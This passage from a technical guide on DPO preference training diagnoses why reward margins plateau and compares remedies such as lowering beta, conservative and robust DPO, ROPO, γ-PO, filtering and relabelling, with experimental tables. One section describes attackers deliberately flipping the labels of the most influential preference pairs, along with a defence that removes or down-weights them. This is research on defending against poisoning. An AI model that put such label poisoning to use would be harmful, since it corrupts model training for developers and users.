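If training runs out of steps first, the margin m follows the clean-pair formula m + e^m = 1 + kβ²t. When m is large, it is about ln(kβ²t). Halving β divides kβ²t by four, so the margin falls by about 2 ln 2, or 1.39.

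Early in an Adam run, the gap Δ is about ct/2 for any β, so halving β leaves Δ unchanged and halves the margin m. Early in an SGD run, Δ is about kβt/2, so halving β halves Δ and cuts m to a quarter.

For Run A, which starts with m = 4.0 and Δ = 8, the exact formulas give:

| What limits the run | m after halving | Δ after halving |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling | 4.0 | 16 |
| Gradient floor under SGD | 3.3 | 13.2 |
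| Step budget under SGD | 2.6 | 10.2 |

The noise row is only for comparison, because the low gradient weight already rules out a noise ceiling. Δ grows even in the saturated cases.

Under Adam, this test can't reliably separate saturation from noise. If the step budget is the limit, the Adam formula predicts that m falls by about ln 2. But Adam also cancels the factor of beta in the gradient, so training can instead stop once σ(−m) falls to a fixed value, whatever beta is. Then m stays the same and Δ doubles, as they would at a noise ceiling. Kruzhilov similarly says that Adam restores a nearly constant βΔ. The gradient weight is therefore needed to tell the two causes apart. A weight of about 0.02 means saturation, and 0.375 means conflicting labels.

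The original run's margin curve gives a prediction of the SGD result without retraining. If the gradients of Δ stay roughly constant, the margin's growth depends on beta and time only through β²t, so the run with half the beta should end at the margin the original run had reached after a quarter of its accumulated learning rate. Under the Adam formula, it should end at the margin the original had reached after half. If the original margin was still rising at that point, the new run may end lower even though conflicting labels caused the final plateau.

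A single dataset can also mix regimes. Suppose half the pairs are clean and have reached a margin of 4, while the other half have 75% agreement and a logged average of 0.55. The overall average is 2.27. If the step budget limits the clean half under SGD, halving beta lowers that half's margin to 2.55 and doesn't change the other half's. The overall average falls by 0.72 to 1.55, which is almost exactly the drop a gradient floor would produce in a dataset with no noise. Plotting the two groups separately avoids confusing these cases.

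Three comparisons from Kruzhilov's SGD sweep on HelpSteer3 show that results on real data can be mixed. Each margin is the mean Δ multiplied by beta.

| Change in beta | Mean held-out Δ | Margin | Nearest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.02 | 29.4 to 45.4 | 1.18 to 0.91 | Between a ceiling and saturation |
| 0.02 to 0.01 | 45.4 to 75.1 | 0.91 to 0.75 | Closer to a ceiling |
| 0.003 to 0.0015 | 152 to 73.3 | 0.46 to 0.11 | Early SGD |

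The last row fits almost perfectly, since Δ halves and the margin falls to about a quarter. When beta drops from 0.02 to 0.01, Δ grows by 65% instead of doubling, and the margin falls by 0.16, whereas pure saturation would lower it by at least 0.69. A mixture of disputed and clean pairs could explain this, as could the slower training at the lower beta. We can't tell which from the sweep, because Kruzhilov did not vary the labels.

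It also helps to read some outputs from the new run, because a larger Δ is not an improvement if the model has stopped writing sensible text. *Less is More* shows abnormal responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct after DPO with a beta of 0.01.

### Tests on the data

The data test that takes the least compute is to overfit about a hundred pairs, using a constant learning rate, the same beta as before, and perhaps thirty passes through the pairs. The set should exclude duplicates with opposite labels, since no model can fit both. The training margin should climb past 3 and the accuracy should approach 100%, even if some labels are wrong.

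If the margin climbs, the pipeline can train, and the labels become a more likely cause in Run C. If it stays at zero, relabelling the data would waste time, because the fault is more likely to be in the learning rate, the text processing or the trainable parameters. Repeating the test at ten times the learning rate will help narrow down the cause. A rising margin doesn't show whether the labels are good or how well the model generalises. The prediction is based on the theory of unanimous labels and the memorisation experiments with small classifiers described earlier.

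Blind relabelling tests the labels directly. Draw about 200 pairs at random, shuffle the order of the responses, and hide both the original label and the model's margin from the new annotators. If the new labels come from the same kind of annotator as the old ones, two labels for the same pair match with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)².

If a is the match rate, the label agreement p is (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. A match rate of 62.5% therefore means a label agreement of 75%, which is what Run B would need. With 200 pairs, the uncertainty on that match rate is about ±7 percentage points, so p could be anywhere from 67% to 81%. If the new annotators are experts who almost never err, the match rate is itself an estimate of p.

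Several new labels per pair are more useful than one. If the new annotators agree with each other but not with the original label, that label was probably reversed. If they disagree with each other, the two responses are nearly tied or people really do differ over which is better. If they nearly always match the original labels while the model's held-out accuracy stays at 75%, the labels are fine and the model can't predict them. Relabelling won't reveal a bias that the old and new annotators share.

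Choosing the sample by low margin inflates the apparent error rate, and Lee and colleagues dispute that a pair's margin indicates its label quality at all. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that one label per pair can't identify every reversed label in a large dataset unless the true margins are very large. By its error formula, checking 60,000 pairs with only one expected mistake would require a margin of about 11 (ln 60,000) on every pair.

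Another test is to train one model on a clean subset and another on a suspect subset, with the same settings and number of pairs, and evaluate both on the same trusted held-out pairs. If the clean subset gives a higher margin, the cause is something about the suspect pairs and not beta, which was the same in both runs. Those pairs may still have correct labels but be difficult or contain similarly worded responses. Choosing the subsets by annotator or data source reduces this problem, whereas choosing them by the model's own margin nearly guarantees different curves. If both margins flatten at the same level, the suspect labels may be no worse than the clean ones, or a shared problem such as a low learning rate may limit both runs.

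Experiments directly support this test. Guo and colleagues published separate margin curves for prompts with high and low preference variance, and *Less is More* compared pairs with small and large margins. Neither comparison isolates labelling mistakes, for the reasons just given.

The last test reverses a known share of the training labels and leaves the held-out labels unchanged. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) similarly trained on corrupted pairs and measured accuracy on a test set without added noise. It used a model to decide which pairs to reverse, so its errors depended on the pair, but the effect of random reversals is easier to predict.

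If 10% of the labels were reversed at random, Run A's logged training margin should fall from 4.0 to about 1.76, because its previously unanimous labels would now conflict and limit the margin. Run B's agreement would drop from 75% to 70% and its logged margin from 0.55 to 0.34. On the unchanged held-out labels, its margin would be 0.42. Run C's margin would stay at zero whether its labels were random or training had never started, so the test can't distinguish those two causes.

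The size of the drop in held-out margin also doesn't show whether Run B had reached its ceiling. Early in training, reversing 10% of the labels weakens the average push towards the better response by 20%, and the held-out margin falls by about the same percentage. At the ceiling, the same reversal lowers the margin by 23%. Real runs vary too much for anyone to detect a difference that small.

Most published flip experiments don't measure the margin. Gao and colleagues reported win rates. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tested film reviews with 0% and 40% of pairs reversed, using a sentiment classifier to score the outputs. It also measured accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue data across several betas and noise levels. Varying both beta and noise is the right design for separating their effects, but the experiment would also need to record m and Δ. The drops predicted here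 for Runs A and B are based on the derivations.

### The cheapest order

The time estimates below are based on Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, in which one epoch of about 36,000 pairs took 12.4 hours. A full run is six epochs. The relabelling estimates are for one new label per pair, at an assumed three minutes each.

| Order | Test | Extra cost | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divide m by beta, compare loss with accuracy, plot m against accumulated learning rate | Minutes | Derivations |
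| 2 | Read tokenised pairs and plot pair margins | Under an hour | Published histograms; the signatures come from derivations |
| 3 | Overfit 100 pairs | About 1 hour | Derivations and classifier experiments |
| 4 | Compare clean and suspect subsets of 9,000 pairs for one epoch each | About 6 hours | Published DPO margin curves |
| 5 | Relabel 200 pairs blind | About 10 hours of annotators' time | Derivation |
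| 6 | Halve beta and retrain | About 74 hours | Derivations, with partial support from Kruzhilov's sweep |
| 7 | Add flips and retrain | About 74 hours for each noise level | Published experiments for accuracy and win rate; derivations for the margin |

Few runs need all seven checks. The hundred-pair test should come first for Run C. Run B's results already show that the model can learn, so relabelling would help more there. For Run A, held-out accuracy is the first thing to measure. If it is high, the only reason to halve beta is to see whether a policy further from the reference writes better answers.

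## What should be changed once the cause is known?

A saturated run with a large beta needs a smaller beta and usually a new learning rate. A run on conflicting labels needs either a loss that allows for wrong labels or better data. Several of these remedies move the reward margin by changing its formula, so a larger margin afterwards is weak evidence of improvement. A remedy has worked if the policy ranks trustworthy held-out pairs more accurately and writes better answers.

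### Lowering beta

Run A had a beta of 0.5, a margin of 4 and a log-ratio gap of only 8 nats. Suppose its held-out accuracy is good but its answers have hardly changed, so we lower beta to 0.1. The clean-pair formulas give these results for the same number of steps:

| Setting | m | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, beta 0.5 | 4.0 | 8 |
| Beta 0.1, SGD, same learning rate | 0.9 | 9 |
| Beta 0.1, SGD, 5 times the learning rate | 2.3 | 23 |
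| Beta 0.1, SGD, 25 times the learning rate | 4.0 | 40 |
| Beta 0.1, Adam, same learning rate | 2.3 | 23 |

With SGD and the old learning rate, lowering beta achieves almost nothing, because it also shrinks every gradient. At the start of the HelpSteer3 runs, Kruzhilov found that the first logged gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of betas. Raising the learning rate by the same factor that beta was lowered therefore restores the first steps to their old size. Restoring the old margin would take 25 times the old learning rate, which would probably make a real run diverge. With Adam, the old learning rate is a sensible place to start.

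Lowering beta can move the policy too far from the reference model. In every row with the lower beta, Δ grows while the margin falls or stays the same. In a comparison with five seeds per beta, Kruzhilov's policies ended at a KL of 0.54 nats per token with a beta of 0.01 and 0.83 with a beta of 0.002. Over a 200-token answer, even the smaller KL adds up to 108 nats. In the UltraFeedback runs described earlier, the policy with three times the KL scored 14 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. It's safer to halve beta repeatedly, reading some outputs after each change, than to jump straight to 0.01.

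Lowering beta does not help with conflicting labels. It sends the policy further from the reference to reach the same margin.

### A loss without beta in the gradient

Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that separates beta from the step size:

(1/β) · ln((1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2).

The ordinary DPO loss is ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Dividing by 2 inside the logarithm subtracts ln 2, so the new loss starts at 0 instead of 0.693. Dividing the whole expression by beta cancels the multiplier in the gradient, leaving

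d(loss)/dΔ = −σ(−βΔ).

The initial gradient with respect to Δ now has magnitude one half at any beta. For a fixed beta, neither operation moves the optimum, because they only shift and rescale the loss.

The rescaled loss also separates runs whose ordinary losses are nearly equal. Kruzhilov's two UltraFeedback runs had losses of 0.521 at a beta of 0.01 and 0.522 at 0.02. Subtracting ln 2 and dividing by beta gives −17.2 and −8.6, which clearly shows that the first policy moved further.

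As beta approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2, and every pair keeps a weight of one half throughout training. This prevents saturation, but it also removes the limit on how far training pushes a disputed pair. At 75% agreement, the average push towards the majority response stays at 0.25, however large the gap already is. Kruzhilov describes this limit as less regularised and does not recommend it as a default.

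Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the new formula changes the optimum, and accepts that retuning the learning rate partly compensates for the coupling and that adaptive optimisers often mask it. Someone who has already tuned DPO well has little reason to expect a better model from the switch. The formula mainly makes it easier to search over betas under SGD. After switching, the clipping threshold and the weight of any loss added to the DPO loss need checking. At a beta of 0.1, the raw gradients are ten times larger, so a fixed threshold will clip them more often, and the added loss will have a tenth of its former relative weight.

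### Conservative DPO

With a flip rate of ε, the policy predicts the recorded label with probability

(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m).

The negative logarithm of this expression is a natural loss for noisy labels. Chowdhury and colleagues show that swapping the order of averaging and taking logarithms gives an upper bound on it. With L(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss, the bound is

(1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m).

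This is conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023. It treats each pair as if a fraction ε of its label pointed the other way. Its gradient weight is σ(−m) − ε, so the push stops when σ(−m) = ε, at a margin of

m = ln((1 − ε) / ε).

The cap on the margin is 2.94 for an ε of 5%, 2.20 for 10%, 1.39 for 20% and 0.41 for 40%. Above the cap, the pair's weight is negative, so training pushes the margin back down.

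Conservative DPO therefore deliberately makes the margin plateau, as noisy labels do. This helps if the model would otherwise memorise individual pairs, because it limits the damage a wrong label can do. If the labels already conflict, though, the loss lowers the margin further. At 90% agreement, the margin settles at 2.20 under plain DPO. Adding an ε of 10% reduces the effective agreement to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the margin settles at 1.52.

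Chowdhury and colleagues object that neither the conservative loss nor the exact noisy likelihood averages to the clean DPO loss. This matters less than it sounds for the exact likelihood, because its minimum is where the predicted share of noisy labels equals the observed share, which happens at the clean margin if ε is correct.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

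((1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)) / (1 − 2ε).

Since L(−m) = L(m) + m, this simplifies to

L(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

The second term is linear, so it adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the gradient weight: 0.125 for an ε of 10%, 0.33 for 20% and 2 for 40%. This constant keeps pushing up a single pair's margin even after the ordinary weight has vanished.

The correction works on average over many pairs. The intact labels, a fraction 1 − ε of the total, each give the margin m an extra push up, and the reversed labels, a fraction ε, each give it an equal push down. The average extra push is ε upward, which exactly cancels the downward pull of the reversed labels in the ordinary loss. The average loss is therefore L(m), the loss on clean labels.

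Take the earlier example, in which 90% of careful judges prefer A and a fault then reverses 20% of the labels, leaving 74% agreement. With ε set correctly to 20%, the three losses give:

| Loss | Margin of A over B | Logged average margin | Margin of one memorised pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | 0.50 | No limit, but the push fades |
| Conservative DPO | 0.59 | 0.28 | Stops at 1.39 |
| Robust DPO | 2.20 | 1.05 | No limit, and the push never falls below 0.33 |

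Only robust DPO recovers the judges' margin of 2.20.

A plateau therefore has different possible causes under each loss. Under conservative DPO, a flat margin near the cap with almost perfect accuracy may result only from the chosen ε. Under robust DPO, saturation cannot flatten the curve, so either opposing labels are cancelling each other out or the learning rate has decayed to almost zero. At an ε of 10%, the conservative loss cannot fall below 0.33 even if every label is right, whereas the robust loss can go negative without anything being wrong.

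Some later papers confuse conservative DPO with robust DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents the conservative formula as robust DPO. The quickest check in code is the sign in front of the reversed term, which is a minus in the original robust loss. That loss is also divided by 1 − 2ε.

The correction needs more data, because the added gradient terms are large and mostly cancel. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis of simplified policies, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of flipped labels. The same factor appears in Im and Li's theory, and it equals 25 when 40% of labels are flipped.

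### Do the two losses work?

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO and conservative DPO on film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2 Large continued the first 20 tokens of each review, and a sentiment classifier picked the more positive of two continuations. They took 10,000 pairs with a clear difference, reversed 40% of the labels and trained on them. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. Plain DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

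This setting is close to the best case for the robust loss because the flips are uniform and there are no near ties. The result for conservative DPO also depends on the setting. Using the conservative loss to train a separate reward model for reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust version reached 0.94.

On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues they added no flips. They tried four values of ε for robust DPO, found 10% best on held-out accuracy, and used the same value for conservative DPO. The figures are improvements in win rate over the starting model:

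| Model | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

They tuned ε only for the robust loss, which biases the comparison in its favor. The best ε is well below the 25–30% noise rate that Im and Li cite for this dataset. Either that estimate is too high or the best ε does not measure the noise rate. The second would be unsurprising if the errors are not uniform.

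Liang and colleagues compared the same losses on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and found robust DPO less impressive. They reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels and had GPT-4 judge the outputs. The table gives Mistral-7B's win rates against an older OpenAI model on UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred summaries on TL;DR.

| Method | UltraFeedback 0% | 20% | 40% | TL;DR 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
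| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| Robust DPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

Robust DPO beats plain DPO here only at 40% flips, and only slightly. With Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, its advantage at 40% was larger, 46.0 to 35.2. Conservative DPO trails plain DPO in every column. Its 14-point deficit on UltraFeedback with no added flips is large enough to suggest poor tuning, and the DPO figure it is compared with comes from a published model that Liang and colleagues did not train.

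### Giving contradictory labels less weight

ROPO, the last row of the table, is Liang and colleagues' own method. It combines a new loss with filtering and new training pairs.

ROPO's loss adds a multiple of σ(−m) to the DPO loss, so a label that contradicts a confident policy loses most of its influence. With ROPO's standard settings, the gradient weights at margins of 0, −2 and −5 are 1.0, 0.59 and 0.27, whereas DPO's rise from 0.5 to 0.99.

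The added term raises the limit that conflicting labels put on the margin. When 75% of the labels agree, the average gradient reaches zero at a margin of 3.4, compared with 1.1 under DPO. Used alone, the term would push the policy to certainty whenever more than half of the labels agree. This is right if the minority labels are mistakes, but it erases the minority view if they reflect real preferences. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly for this reason.

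Between rounds of training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped prompt, it samples new responses from the model, pairs the original responses with these new ones, treating the new ones as rejected, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the training data.

Liang and colleagues added ROPO's components one at a time on UltraFeedback with 40% of the preference labels flipped. The new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it further to 88.1%, and the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%. They call filtering the most effective component, but in their results the loss contributed more at both 20% and 40% flips. The new pairs helped most when no flips were added, so part of ROPO's lead comes from extra data and has little to do with noise.

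More training also widened ROPO's lead over DPO. On TL;DR with 20% of the labels flipped, ROPO rose from 68.8 after one epoch to 77.8 after three, while DPO fell from 56.8 to 48.6. DPO may have begun to memorise the flipped labels, which would explain its decline.

### Setting a different target for each pair

Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, subtracts a target γ from each pair's margin m, so the loss becomes −log σ(m − γ). Pairs with a large margin get a higher target and so contribute to the gradient for longer, while ambiguous pairs get a lower one. A penalty keeps the targets from differing too much.

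A positive target raises the margin by construction. If 75% of the labels for each pair agree and every pair has a target of 1, the margin settles at 1.78 instead of the 1.10 it reaches without a target, even though the labels are the same.

The test with reversed labels used SimPO, a method related to DPO that has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The benchmark score below averages two win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and one on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. All runs started from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

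| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| SimPO with the loss labelled robust | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| SimPO with γ-PO | 26.3 | 24.7 |

γ-PO's gain over SimPO is about 1.5 points, and AlpacaEval 2 alone has a standard error of about 1.4. The middle row is hard to interpret because the paper prints the conservative formula under that row's name. γ-PO takes only 0.7% more computing time than DPO, so a small gain could still be worth having if it were reliable.

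A later rerun casts doubt on that. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) applied γ-PO to DPO on HelpSteer3 and compared it with plain DPO on two sets of held-out prompts. γ-PO won 47.3% and 54.6% of comparisons with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 53.6% and 49.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. They did not fully retune the older methods, so these mixed results are weak evidence against γ-PO, but they also give it little support.

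Khorasani and colleagues' own method uses information that DPO discards, namely how strongly the annotators preferred the chosen response. Its comparison score is

(m − τk) / q,

where k is the recorded strength, τ scales it, and q is a number between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. A larger q softens the loss around the target. To estimate q, they train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and fit a small network to the margins on the prompts that each policy has not seen. The strongest version also divides each response's log-ratio by its length.

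With the 8-billion-parameter model, this version won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts and 65.3% on another 800, according to a reward model. Its answers were slightly shorter, so length doesn't explain the preference. Fixing q at 1 lowered the win rates to 62.0% and 56.6%, which suggests that the learned scale helps. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it won 21.6% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, while DPO won 16.4%.

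Khorasani and colleagues point out that q may reflect task difficulty or errors in the auxiliary policies, so it is not a reliable measure of label noise. Most prompts also have only one pair of responses, which is too few to estimate noise for each prompt separately. The main results use one training seed, and the five auxiliary policies require considerable extra compute. The method is worth trying on a dataset with strength ratings, but it does not test whether label noise caused the original plateau.

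### Labels that someone flipped on purpose

An attacker would reverse the labels of pairs whose two responses differ most, because this does the most damage. Reversing a label changes that pair's gradient by β times the gradient of Δ, since the weights σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) build a defence on this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They study policies that are linear in fixed text features, for which the size of this change is known before training. Given an upper limit K on the number of flips, their method removes the K pairs that could do the most damage. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version is designed to identify which labels the attacker reversed.

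They trained on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, and reversed 30% of the labels. They then measured the KL divergence between their policy and one trained on clean labels. When the attack reversed the labels of the most influential pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 with reduced weights and 0.018 with removal. The benefit was much smaller against an attack that steered the policy towards a chosen target. With the same extra penalty on parameter changes in each case, removal lowered the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118.

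The defence works less well against accidental noise. If 30% of labels are reversed at random, about 70% of the removed pairs have correct labels, and the flip rate among the remaining pairs is still 30%. Yang and colleagues also report that at flip rates below 20%, the harm from losing data can exceed the benefit. Their main experiments train a linear model on sentence embeddings, so the numbers may not apply to a full language model.

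The pairs this defence removes also have the fastest-growing margins, because Δ rises with the squared size of its gradient. A successful defence could therefore slow the growth of the average margin.

### Relabelling or filtering?

Changing the loss leaves the wrong labels in the dataset. Filtering removes some of them, usually along with many good ones. In a test on TL;DR, Liang and colleagues checked the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. With ROPO's loss, 60% of those pairs had reversed labels, so filtering them out would also have removed the 40% with unaltered labels. With DPO's loss, about 34% had reversed labels.

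Suppose a dataset has 20% reversed labels and no other disagreement. If the worst fifth of the pairs is removed and 60% of those pairs are reversed, 10% of the remaining labels are reversed, and the ceiling on the DPO reward margin rises from 1.39 to 2.20. If only 34% of the removed pairs are reversed, 16.5% of the remaining labels are reversed, and the ceiling rises only to 1.62.

Plain DPO is poor at filtering out bad labels because its losses on good and bad labels overlap until training is nearly finished. Liang and colleagues prove that, for two pairs with 60% true agreement and 30% flips, the intact label is guaranteed to have the lower loss only if the policy's predicted preferences are within 4 percentage points of their final values. Training for longer is risky too, because a model that has memorised a wrong label gives it a low loss. In their runs, the gap between the losses on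 good and bad labels narrowed as DPO training continued.

The correct pairs that a filter removes are often the hard ones, from which the model may have the most left to learn. A filter can also remove nearly all examples of a rare kind of prompt. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a filter removes a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination because its only recorded label is wrong.

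Filtering by loss raises the logged average margin even if it doesn't improve the policy. In Run B, 75% of the pairs have a margin of 1.10 and 25% have −1.10. Dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest loss removes only pairs with negative margins, and the logged average rises from 0.55 to 0.96 before any further training.

Relabelling keeps the hard pairs but takes far more human time than filtering. At three minutes per label, 36,000 pairs would take 1,800 hours. A compromise is to relabel only the fifth with the highest loss, which is 7,200 pairs and would take 360 hours. If 60% of these had reversed labels, filtering them out would lose 2,880 correctly labelled pairs. Relabelling by annotators who are right 90% of the time would keep all 7,200, with about 720 wrong labels. The annotators should work blind, as in the relabelling test.

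Relabelling works best for reversed labels. When two responses are nearly tied, another label would be almost random, so it is better to drop the pair or accept its small margin. When annotators have lasting, opposed preferences, neither relabelling nor filtering settles whose preference the model should follow.

### When the flip rate is a guess

Conservative and robust DPO both need a value for ε, and outside experiments hardly anyone knows it. Robust DPO is especially sensitive to a guess that is too high. If a share p of the recorded labels favours A, its margin settles where

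σ(m) = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

It is safer to guess ε too low than too high. In the example with 74% agreement, the correct ε of 20% gives a margin of 2.20. Guessing 10% gives 1.39, which is still better than plain DPO's 1.05. Guessing 25% gives 3.89, and at 26% the margin has no limit.

A single ε also fits real data poorly because labeling errors are concentrated in close pairs. With ε at 20%, a clear pair with 98% agreement has no finite optimum under robust DPO, so training keeps increasing its margin even though the pair needed no correction. For a near tie with 55% agreement, the margin settles at 0.34 instead of 0.20, which exaggerates a slight preference.

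Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. This can work even if the held-out labels contain random flips. A policy with true accuracy a then has an expected measured accuracy of

ε + (1 − 2ε) · a,

so the better policy still tends to score higher, but the differences shrink. At 20% flips, a true gain of 5 percentage points looks like 3. Detecting it takes a larger held-out set, or a smaller one with carefully checked labels. If the errors are systematic, such as a preference for long answers, the ranking itself can be wrong, and more pairs from the same annotators will not correct it.

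Held-out accuracy covers only existing responses, so people or a judge model that did not produce the training labels should separately check the answers the policy generates, accounting for answer length. If accuracy and answer quality both improve while the reward margin falls, the remedy has worked.
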